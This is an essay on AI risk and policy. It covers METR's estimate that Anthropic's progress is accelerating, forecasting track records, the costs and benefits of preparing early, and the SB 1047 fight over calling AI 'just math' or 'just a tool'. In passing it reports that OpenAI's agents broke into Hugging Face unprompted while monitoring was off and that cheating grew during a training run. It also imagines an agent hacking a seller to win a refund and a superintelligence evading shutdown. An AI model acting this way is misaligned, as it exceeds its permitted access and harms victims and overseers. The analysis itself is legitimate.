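After 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data, however, METR reported on November 5 that the company's models were improving faster than before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the rate as 1.9 times that before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index and included models that the company had not released. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and it guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in the research.

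Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it would give competitors a road map. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other doubts that METR raised. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. METR's wider range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times. METR gave little weight to employees' claims that the newest model made them 12 times as productive.

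If AI speeds up AI research, each improvement could bring the next one sooner. Naam calculates that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, because improvements get harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to improve at AI research as they did at mathematics, where they went from failing at four-digit sums to solving a famous open problem in about three years. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, presents both cases and argues that the question matters less than it seems, since progress at the current rate would also make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

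### Who has been wrong

Over the past few years, AI systems have repeatedly done better on benchmarks than skeptics expected. GPT-4's success on the Marcus problems is one example. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recalls that Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and, two months later, "alien tools" that were rocking his profession. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, concluded from recent benchmark results in 2026 that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

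Even people who take the risk seriously have underestimated AI's progress. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

Bold forecasts have failed too. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described AI systems that automate AI research and become superintelligent within about three years. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) soon began to grade it. One read the scenario's curve as requiring an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, when GPT-5 had just managed 25 minutes. He correctly doubted that any model would get there that year. Claude Opus 4.5, measured in December, reached 27 minutes. Another commenter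 noted that the scenario had models scoring 85% on a standard test of software repair by August 2025, when the best score was about 75%.

Whether AI progress is now behind or ahead of *AI 2027* depends on the measure. The scenario put the 80% horizon at about 11 hours by July 2026. Naam's conversion from the Epoch index gives Astra that horizon in September, two months late, but results on OpenAI's internal tasks indicate that the real figure is a small fraction of that. Zvi argues that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario.

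These examples are a biased sample, because people remember the forecasts that failed most embarrassingly. Still, they suggest that skeptics were most often wrong about how well models would score on tests, while bold forecasters were wrong about timing. They also suggest that high scores have been a poor guide to how well models work unsupervised.

### From a slope to a date

"It will stay weak" is true only if progress stops soon, before AI becomes dangerous. Most objections to extrapolation are that the trend may slow, that the real horizon is shorter than the measured one, or that reliability comes later. Each is a reason to expect AI to reach a dangerous level later, rather than to stop short of it. From Naam's figure of 15 minutes in July 2026, the 80% horizon would reach a 40-hour working week after 7.3 doublings, which would take until late 2028 if each took four months and until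 late 2030 if each took seven. If performance on real work keeps improving more slowly than on benchmarks, it would take longer still. Even Naam, a leading critic of the charts, expects very fast progress by the standards of nearly any other technology.

But even if the trend continues, we can't use it to predict when a catastrophe could happen, because nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to cause one. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with the abilities they had in July, while a plot to take control from people might need months of reliable secrecy. METR's tasks are nearly all done at a computer, so they can't show when AI will be able to talk a novice through growing a virus. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made a similar complaint in 2025 about people who read "AGI in five years" into METR's chart, and argued that the data were evidence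 against the most aggressive forecasts.

The remaining claim is that the path of AI progress is too uncertain to act on. It is uncertain, but that is as much a reason to doubt a confident forecast of "not for decades" as a confident forecast of "by 2027". Whether people should wait for more certainty depends on how long the safeguards would take to build.

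## Preparing before dangerous abilities exist

Andrew Ng gave the most quoted version of premise 4 in the mid-2010s, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, having earlier built AI systems at Google. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he told a San Francisco conference that worrying about killer robots was "like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". He made the same comparison about "evil superintelligence" in *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, an answer that HuffPost reprinted from Quora, and added that people hadn't even landed on Mars yet.

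The comparison works because Mars is nowhere near crowded and nobody can do anything sensible about crowding there until people arrive. Ng thought AI was at a similar stage. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he says he sees no realistic path from the AI work of the time to the disasters people feared. Stanford GSB (2017) reports his view that sentient AI might take hundreds or thousands of years, if it comes at all. However, a system can do great harm without being sentient. Yann LeCun's position was milder. According to a commenter on the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, he thought human-level AI would raise important issues once it was near, but that until then people should talk about them and not act.

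Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. He also thought Ng's Mars analogy used the wrong problem. Companies were already putting huge resources into more capable AI, so he thought a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without working out what people would breathe there.

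The second reply is better than the first. The asteroid example assumes that astronomers have found the object and calculated its path, whereas Ng denied that anything was on a collision course. The Noema essay uses asteroids to make the opposite point: everyone knows that a large one could hit the Earth, yet governments spend relatively little on the danger because it is improbable and other problems are more pressing. But governments do spend some money on it, and in 2022 NASA flew a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid to test whether the impact would change its orbit. A small budget can pay for searching for asteroids and testing a defense, and both are most useful before anyone finds an asteroid on a collision course.

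Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, relied on a survey in which most experts put superintelligence more than 25 years away, which he called "beyond the foreseeable horizon". A reply, MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether people should ignore a catastrophe just because it is more than 25 years off, when 25 years is not much time for some problems.

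### Smoke without an alarm

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues that people who are waiting for a clear sign that it is time to start preparing will not get one. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time.

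Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expects plenty of evidence that AGI is coming, but nothing that will let everyone react at once without fear of embarrassment.

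Yudkowsky also doubts that experts can see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first reactor. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years, and only two of them answered. He also cites a survey in which researchers asked when all occupations would be automated gave a median of 121 years, while those asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a median of 44. A commenter points out that the first group had just answered questions about particular occupations, which may have led them to give a later date.

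In all the historical examples, the technology came sooner than expected. Yudkowsky admits that people also said "decades" when it really was decades. He argues that a forecaster who can't see how to do something feels the same whether it is near or decades away, so the feeling is poor evidence about the date.

What has happened since 2017 partly supports him. Coxon and the skeptics disagreed about what the Hugging Face attack meant, so that warning sign was open to argument. But the fear of looking foolish seems to have weakened. In his 2023 letter *Existential Risk?*, Ng wrote that he still struggled to see how AI could cause extinction, though he felt obliged to keep an open mind because scientists he respected had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. He was arranging to speak with people who might explain the risk. The statement had made the subject respectable enough for him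 to look into.

### From moonshine to the bomb

People who warn about AI often tell a story from nuclear physics, as Russell does in Scientific American. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day, the physicist Leo Szilard invented the neutron chain reaction, in which each nuclear reaction releases neutrons that set off more.

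The outline of the story is right. Hargittai's *Leo Szilard* describes Szilard walking along a London street and thinking about a report of the speech in The Times, though it dates the walk only to "one day in September". But the story leaves out a qualification in Rutherford's words. In the fuller report reprinted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he was discussing a particular method, bombarding atoms with protons, which he correctly called a "very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". Newspapers soon dropped the qualification. Two days later, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved hopes of getting energy from atoms to be moonshine.

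The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction cites, believes Rutherford suspected that neutrons might release atomic energy and played down the prospect because he dreaded a new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says he feared the energy might come before people had learned to live in peace. Such a motive is hard to prove, but if Jenkin is right, Rutherford was hiding a worry, and the usual account of him as a complacent expert is wrong.

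Szilard's idea was also far from a bomb. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, explains that it still required fission, the splitting of a nucleus by a neutron, which the chemist Otto Hahn discovered in uranium in December 1938. Over the previous six years, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had realized that a chain reaction was possible. Within about a week of fission becoming public in January 1939, three more physicists independently realized this. The first bomb exploded in July 1945, almost 12 years after Rutherford's speech.

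So the story supports the narrow claim that an expert's low opinion of present methods is weak evidence about methods nobody has found yet. It doesn't show that danger can follow a denial overnight. It also fits Yudkowsky's title badly, because for physicists the discovery of fission was close to a fire alarm. By the end of April 1939, the New York Times had printed an article about the possibility of large fission explosions, and German officials had held a secret meeting on the subject.

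Szilard's foresight also achieved less than people sometimes suggest. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarizes an investigation by the researcher Katja Grace. Szilard secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934, but the patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. He had more success persuading colleagues to withhold results, until the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie published in 1939 and several governments started nuclear programs. Grace thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much. MIRI has long argued for early work on AI risk, so it had no obvious reason to publish a lukewarm verdict on a popular precedent, though it says nobody had separately vetted the conclusions.

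### When waiting is safe

The exact condition for waiting is

$$t_D - t_W \ge L$$

Waiting is safe only if a warning clear enough to make people act comes early enough to build safeguards, laws or institutions and get them working before AI can cause a catastrophe. If AI is weak now, it can't cause a catastrophe yet, but that doesn't show how long before the danger the warning will come.

Governments can take years to act even on a good warning. Szilard and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of nuclear weapons in 1939. Ord recounts that the American program then spent three years under a badly run committee, whose head filed away an important British report without showing it to his scientists. Controlling the weapons took far longer than building them, and governments did not open the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature until 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima.

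Suppose that safeguards against some AI catastrophe take five years to build, and there is a 10% chance that the danger will arrive within five years without a clear earlier warning. Anyone who starts now will have only some of the safeguards in place by then, so assume that they remove a third of the loss. Anyone who waits will have none. The expected benefit of starting now is

$$0.10\times\tfrac{1}{3}\approx 3.3\%\ \text{of the loss}$$

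For a catastrophe that would do $3 trillion of damage, early action is worthwhile if it costs less than $100 billion. That cost has to include benefits people give up, such as earlier medical advances. But the calculation may understate the value of starting early, because it leaves out dangers that arrive after the fifth year, when early starters would have all their safeguards and others might not.

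Someone who expects a danger to be decades away can consistently give it a 10% chance of arriving within five years. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay imagines rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start, and it is still 20 just before the 1 comes up. Similarly, a danger with a 2% chance of arriving each year is on average 50 years away, but it has a 9.6% chance of arriving within five. Someone who is sure that several slow steps remain can consistently give a much lower figure for the next five years, but they need a separate reason for being sure of that.

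The Noema essayists object that this sort of reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. Their objection is fair when someone treats extinction as an infinite loss, because any probability above zero then justifies any cost. If the loss is finite, the probability matters. If the chance of the $3 trillion catastrophe were one in a million, early action would be worth at most $1 million.

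People may also prepare for the wrong danger. They might guard against a rogue superintelligence when the real threat is a person with a virus, for example. The table gives the highest cost worth paying, as a share of the loss, for different chances that the preparation fits the danger that arrives:

| Chance that the preparation fits | If the wrong preparation does nothing | If the wrong preparation makes the loss a tenth worse |
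|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 0.7% | Below zero |

In the last case, early action would do harm on balance even if it were free.

Skeptics' best reason to wait is that they may learn what to prepare for. Suppose today's preparations have a 50% chance of fitting the danger, and two more years of research would raise that to 90%. If the 10% risk falls evenly across the five years, 6% remains after the second. Starting then would prevent an expected $0.06\times 0.9\times\frac{1}{3}$, or 1.8% of the loss, slightly more than the 1.7% from starting now. But the late starters will have built less by the time the danger comes. If their safeguards remove a quarter of the loss instead of a third, the figure falls to 1.35%, and starting now is better. Both figures for waiting assume that somebody does the research in the meantime.

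### Checkpoints

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and computer scientist at McGill University, and his three co-authors argue in Noema that the warnings will come early enough because so much would have to happen before a catastrophe. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence may arrive. It would still depend on people for electricity, chips, cables and repairs, so it would have a reason to keep them alive. That would change only if machines could do all the mining, shipping, manufacturing and maintenance without people, and robots are improving much more slowly than software. A superintelligence with control of weapons of mass destruction could kill large numbers of people, but governments would first have to build such systems. People could see the danger growing at each of these steps and intervene.

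In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstruct the argument from several writers. In their version, a superintelligence would become a threat only after passing distinct checkpoints, including the decision to build it and the chance to shut it down. People could intervene at any checkpoint, so they could prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

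Swoboda and colleagues see little promise in checkpoints that come after superintelligence exists. Such a system could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons facilities and leave copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They find the decision not to build it more promising. But people would have to recognize that they were about to build something dangerous, and models have shown abilities that their developers didn't predict. Competing companies would also have to cooperate, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter.

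They dismiss the later checkpoints too quickly. A system that can outthink people may still need them to run a chip factory, and a list of things a superintelligence could do doesn't show how likely it is to succeed. Richards's point about physical dependence is still a good reason to expect a takeover to take time.

The bigger problem is that these checkpoints apply only to a rogue superintelligence. A person who uses AI to start a pandemic doesn't need an automated economy. In 2016, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, suggested that people would notice an AI causing their extinction and turn the computers off. By 2023, as Swoboda and colleagues note, he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use.

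Someone with the authority to act also has to be watching the checkpoint. OpenAI missed a chance to intervene in July because its monitoring system wasn't running. People can use a checkpoint to prevent harm only if they have prepared for it, so the checkpoints argument is a poor reason to do nothing today.

### Rules that come too early

Richards and his co-authors are more persuasive about the harm preparation can do. A ban on publishing AI models might hinder a future rogue system, but it could also make models harder for outsiders to examine and protect large companies from competition. Requiring researchers to fill in questionnaires about extinction could distract them from checking whether their results are reproducible or their models are biased. Governments can pass only a limited number of laws each year. In his letter, Ng similarly complains about regulators who spend time on AI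 launching nuclear weapons instead of on privacy or antitrust law. Swoboda and colleagues find no empirical support for the claim that talk of extinction has distracted people from present harms, but a poorly targeted law could still do the damage Richards describes.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve fast. They still want governments to prepare by reducing the uncertainty about AI's risks and making society resilient, meaning better able to limit the damage and recover when something goes wrong.

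"AI as Normal Technology" opposes what it calls nonproliferation, keeping powerful models in a few trusted hands. It argues that this policy would be hard to enforce and would make everyone dependent on those few organizations never failing. In one example, it argues that email filters are a better place than the model to stop phishing, because a model asked to write a persuasive business email can't tell whether the sender is a fraudster. It also argues that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

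Resilience does well in the calculation above because it helps against many dangers. A vaccine factory is useful whether a virus came from an animal, a laboratory accident or an attacker using a chatbot, so the preparation is likely to fit the danger. However, resilience can't help anyone recover from extinction, and vaccine factories and spare equipment for power grids can take years to build. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Russell about superintelligence, but their program would also have to start before the damage occurs.

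### The evidence dilemma

The first edition (January 2025) of the International AI Safety Report, a review by an international panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes this problem as an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance may leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk.

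Gathering evidence takes time too. By the time Hong and colleagues published their laboratory trial, companies had released newer models than the ones it tested.

The report describes two partial solutions. Developers or governments can agree in advance on specific safeguards that take effect if tests find a new risk, or governments can require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. A skeptic and a worried person can both sign the first kind of agreement, because the skeptic expects that the safeguards will never take effect.

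But the trigger has to go off at least one lead time before the danger. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months and a safeguard takes a year, the trigger must be set three doublings below the dangerous level, or at an eighth of it. That is feasible if someone knows roughly where the dangerous level is. A safeguard that takes five years would need a trigger 15 doublings below, at about 1/33,000 of the dangerous level. Even if the doubling time were seven months, the trigger would have to be at about 1/380. So a policy of waiting for a trigger would still mean starting work on slow safeguards now.

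### Measures that don't depend on the forecast

Some preparation is worth doing even if AI progress stalls next year. Testing is the clearest case, because it can show that the skeptics are right. Tests also take time to prepare, and AISI needed five months for its Zero Energy network. An institute that began building tests only after a disaster would have none ready for the next model.

When companies have to report serious incidents, others can fix the same fault. Reporting matters at least as much if AI is unreliable as if it is powerful, so people who share Nolan Higdon's fear of incompetent machines also have reason to want it. Better computer security keeps out human criminals as well as AI agents, and checks on DNA orders can stop a poisoner working without AI. All these measures have drawbacks. For example, a test that misses an ability can reassure people falsely, and a published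 incident report can teach attackers something. But the drawbacks are small compared with the possible losses, and governments can easily change the measures as they learn more.

Other measures make sense only to someone who is fairly confident that danger is close. Halting the training of new models would delay whatever good those models might do, and if dangerous AI is 50 years away, people would go without that good for decades before the halt prevented any harm. Moving most of a country's research budget into AI safety has the same problem. Limits on publishing model weights are harder to classify. They have the drawbacks that Richards and Narayanan describe, but a government can lift them later, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

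Enforcing a treaty to halt AI development worldwide would be enormously expensive and would require strong evidence that the halt was necessary. Working out how inspectors could check a data center, and what countries would do if one of them cheated, costs far less. If Marcus is right that treaties tend to take a decade, governments that expect to need one in the 2030s should already be negotiating.

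## "Just math" and "just a tool" in disputes over AI law

Governments usually need a law to make AI companies test their models or report accidents. Opponents of such laws often describe AI as math or as a tool, as do people who dismiss catastrophic risk. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in AI companies, did much to popularize both descriptions.

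### Andreessen's essay

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He wrote that AI is "math – code – computers", which people build, own, use and control, and that it will not come alive any more than a toaster will.

Andreessen used the word "math" to deny that AI has motives, not that it has abilities. In the same essay, he calls AI "quite possibly the most important – and best – thing our civilization has ever created" and looks forward to its curing all diseases.

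He described AI as math to reassure readers about killer robots, but he also used that description to argue that AI can't be kept from people who would misuse it. He agreed that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things. But unlike plutonium, he argued, AI consists of math and code, which anyone can get. He wanted governments to enforce existing laws against hacking and bioweapons and to use AI for defense.

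Andreessen also asked what would falsify the fear of AI, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. These were fair questions in 2023. Tests on AISI's simulated networks now provide a small part of the answer, and a law requiring testing would produce more evidence.

The phrase soon entered arguments about law. In March 2024 Andreessen tweeted that "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips" (Fortune, 2024). That July he and his partner Ben Horowitz described a conversation in which they had warned Biden White House officials that regulating the technology instead of its applications might mean banning some higher math (Fortune, 2024). By their account, which is the only public one, the officials replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do so again.

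### California's SB 1047

The largest test of these arguments was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund among its sponsors. The bill covered a model only if its training took more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have to write and follow a safety plan, protect the model from theft, and be able to shut it down. They would also have to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents, and the bill protected whistleblowers (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

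Opponents of SB 1047 used both slogans. Midha (2024) said in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview with an a16z partner, that AI models are "no different than databases or other tools" and called for "zero liability at the model layer". Y Combinator, which funds startups, wrote that responsibility for misuse should rest with "those who abuse these tools", according to Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024). Lovely (2024) reports that Yann LeCun asked whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". LeCun has long doubted that language models can lead to human-level intelligence, but this objection was about the economy.

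Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, answered that the bill required no license and banned no model, and that it mostly wrote into law the safety testing the large companies had already promised to do. Y Combinator had claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake would not count.

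He was right about honest mistakes, but a16z (2024) made a better point in its August reply when it objected that the bill asked officers to describe the size of possible disasters under penalty of perjury, although nobody knows how to measure it. Companies would hire lawyers to list every conceivable risk, and regulators would learn little from the lists. Lawmakers removed the perjury provision later that month.

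Other claims were wrong. Midha said developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly" be used for the listed harms. Lovely points out in *Lies and deception* that the text required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. Lawmakers then weakened the standard to "reasonable care".

Midha's argument about thresholds was more serious. He said that as computing got cheaper, a fixed number of operations would soon cover small developers. But the bill also had the cost test, so if the price of computing halved, a $100 million training run would cost $50 million and no longer be covered. Falling prices would therefore exempt small developers, along with some capable models. Midha's worry applied better to people who modify a large model, because the August text set no minimum cost for modifications. A later amendment set one of $10 million.

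Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, and did not say that AI was only math or only a tool. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave these main reasons:

- The bill looked at a model's size and cost, but smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous or more so.
- It ignored whether anyone used the system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.
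- It might give the public a false sense of security.

He also wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. His concern about small models was reasonable, since some small programs can design toxins. But that was a reason to extend the bill to more models, and his veto left all of them uncovered.

The opponents had put forward four different arguments, sometimes in a single interview:

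1. AI is math, and math cannot be dangerous.
2. Code is speech, so the Constitution protects it.
3. AI is a tool, so the person who uses it is responsible, not the company that made it.
4. Laws should cover the uses of AI, not the models.

A person can accept any one of these and reject the others.

### Whether math can be dangerous

Taken literally, the math argument commits the redescription fallacy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this point at a 2024 conference when he asked, "Isn't your brain just math?" Regulators have not accepted the argument either. Knight Capital's faulty trading program was also math, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $12 million for inadequate controls over it.

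SB 1047 used a count of arithmetic operations to decide which companies had duties, which gives the "just math" slogan some basis. But that was the count's only role, and the duties themselves concerned testing, security and shutdown, not arithmetic.

Andreessen's other use of "math", to mean something that nobody can contain, deserves more attention. Anyone can read how to train a language model, but carrying out the arithmetic is another matter. During training, a leading AI chip of 2024 did perhaps $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second. At that rate, reaching SB 1047's threshold would take

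$$\frac{10^{26}}{4\times10^{14}}=2.5\times10^{11}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 8,000 years on one chip. To finish in three months, a company would need roughly 30,000 chips, along with a building and a power supply that are hard to hide. Plutonium is a better comparison than Andreessen allows, at least until someone publishes the finished model. After that, copying it costs almost nothing, and he is right that no government could get it back.

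The interviewer in Midha's Q&A confused a computer's speed with the total computation used in training. The interviewer said that the bill would have treated Apple's Macintosh G4, a home computer from the 1990s, as a national security threat, and Midha called this "a great historical example". The G4 did about a billion operations a second, so it would have needed some three billion years to reach the bill's threshold.

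### Whether code is speech

In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a license to export it, which could include posting it on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal district judge held that source code, the form of software that programmers read and write, is speech under the First Amendment. In 1999 a federal appeals court agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they required official permission before publication.

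The case offers less protection than people who cite it usually assume. The appeals court stressed that its ruling was narrow and that much software is not expressive. It then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a rehearing took place, so the 1999 ruling is not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that source code is speech, but said the government may have more room to regulate what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech and still upheld an order against posting it.

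Bernstein's program was a short text that other cryptographers could read to learn his idea. A language model's weights are billions of numbers that no person can read in this way, and people publish them mainly so that computers can run them. A court might still protect their publication, since researchers learn from studying them. But SB 1047 did not require permission to publish, so its duties to test a model and guard it against theft were very different from the licensing rules that Bernstein fought.

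In its 14-page letter to Wiener, a16z argued that the bill interfered with trade between states, reached beyond California's borders and was too vague, but it made no separate free-speech claim. Laws that force companies to publish their safety plans may be easier to challenge on free-speech grounds, because the First Amendment also limits compelled speech. In September 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation. Courts are usually more lenient when a law requires companies to disclose plain facts about a product.

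### Whether only the user is responsible

The tool argument has an appealing moral core. A person who stabs someone with a kitchen knife is to blame, and the knife maker isn't. But the law treats few dangerous products as simply as knives:

| Product | What US law asks of the maker |
|---|---|
| Cars | Meet federal safety standards, and design for the crashes that drivers will foreseeably have |
| Drugs | Show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, although doctors and patients decide how to use it |
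| Industrial chemicals | Submit a new chemical for government review before manufacturing it |
| Guns | Much less, since a 2005 law shields makers from most lawsuits over crimes people commit with guns |

Guns are the best example for defenders of the tool argument, but Congress had to pass a special law to protect gun makers from liability when others misuse their guns. This suggests that toolmakers don't get such protection automatically.

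Midha compared the bill to holding car makers liable for "every accident caused by a driver who's modified their car". Courts often excuse manufacturers when a customer makes a change nobody could have foreseen. But people routinely modify AI models, and some remove the safeguards, so developers can foresee this. SB 1047 also didn't make developers pay for every accident. In its final form, their liability depended on whether they had taken reasonable care.

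Judges have a well-known way of thinking about reasonable care, from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A precaution is required if its cost is less than the expected harm that it prevents:

$$B < \Delta P\times L$$

Here $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $\Delta P$ is how much it lowers the probability of the harm, and $L$ is the size of the loss. Suppose a safety test costs $5 million and lowers the chance of a disaster by one in 1,000. If the disaster would cost $500 million, the test prevents an expected loss of $500,000, and a company may reasonably skip it. If the disaster would cost $50 billion, the test prevents an expected loss of $50 million, and skipping it would be negligent. A company's duties for the same tool can therefore change as the tool's possible harms grow.

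Punishing only the user also works badly for very large harms. A terrorist who causes $50 billion of damage can't pay for it and may not mind going to prison. Andreessen was probably right that every serious misuse of AI he had heard of was already a crime, and a16z made the same point about weapons of mass destruction. But the law can also require precautions against acts that are already crimes, as it does when it makes pharmacies lock up their opioids to prevent theft.

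### When nobody gave the order

Unlike a knife, an AI agent chooses steps that its user never mentioned. Suppose a customer asks an agent to get a refund, and it breaks into the seller's computers to do so. The customer didn't order the break-in and may not have known that it was possible. In its letter, Y Combinator excused developers because they "cannot predict all possible applications of their models". The same reasoning would excuse users, who can't predict all the methods an agent may choose. If both are excused, the seller has to bear the loss.

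The tool argument works better for the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody told the agents to carry it out, but OpenAI had built them, set their task and run them, so the maker and the user were the same company. Cases will be harder when a customer runs someone else's model. An employer is generally liable for what an employee does on the job, even without having ordered it, and courts could treat a company that uses agents the same way. But the developer often knows more about the danger. OpenAI could see that cheating had become more common during a training run, and a customer could not have.

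Some companies have tried to blame the software. In 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount, the airline told a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay. A California law passed in 2025 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by claiming that the AI acted autonomously. Courts must still divide responsibility among those people, and may well assign some to the maker.

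### Rules for uses and rules for models

Andrew Ng made the best-known case for regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself. He wrote in TIME that SB 1047 "makes the fundamental mistake of regulating a general purpose technology", as quoted in *AI safety showdown*. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, he compared AI to an electric motor, which can be used in a blender or a guided bomb. He argued that if motor makers were held responsible for every bomb containing their motors, they would stop making useful motors. He also thought it practically impossible for a developer to ensure that nobody would ever use its model to cause $500 million of damage.

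A person can agree with him without thinking AI is weak. Newsom took catastrophic risk seriously and still wanted rules that depended on how people use a system. Someone who expects AI to design new viruses could prefer rules for DNA manufacturers, because the manufacturers would then catch a design from any model, however small. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about phishing is that a model can't distinguish an honest email from a fraudulent one, and this would also be true of a much more capable model.

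The motor comparison fails in one respect. An engineer has to build a motor into a bomb, and a regulator can inspect the factory. Applying a general model may take only a single typed request, made in private. A developer can test the model before release, but nobody can inspect every request that people send to copies on their own computers.

Rules on how AI is used also take effect too late to prevent some dangers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before they were part of any product. A foreign government that steals a model's weights will not obey rules about how to use them. Lawmakers can regulate both the development and the use of AI. The European Union's AI Act sets rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, and separate rules for developers of the largest general models.

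### Ordinary software or the greatest invention

Critics of the industry often say that AI companies tell investors their product will transform the world and tell legislators it is ordinary software. Showing this requires a speaker who says both, and Andreessen comes closest. He told officials that regulating AI as a technology might mean banning math. He writes in his essay that AI is "a computer program like any other", but also that it will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world". In marginal notes on the essay, the critic Alan Jacobs calls this kind of shift "a bait-and-switch con".

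Jacobs is right that the tone changes to suit the argument. But the statements don't contradict each other, because a program can transform the world without having wishes, as electricity did. However, Andreessen can't consistently say that AI is likely to control everything and also that it needs no special rules because it is like any other program.

The charge does not hold for his firm's letter to Wiener. In it, the firm told a legislator that AI "presents profound opportunities" and mattered to the country's growth and security, much as one would expect it to tell investors.

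### New state laws and the race with China

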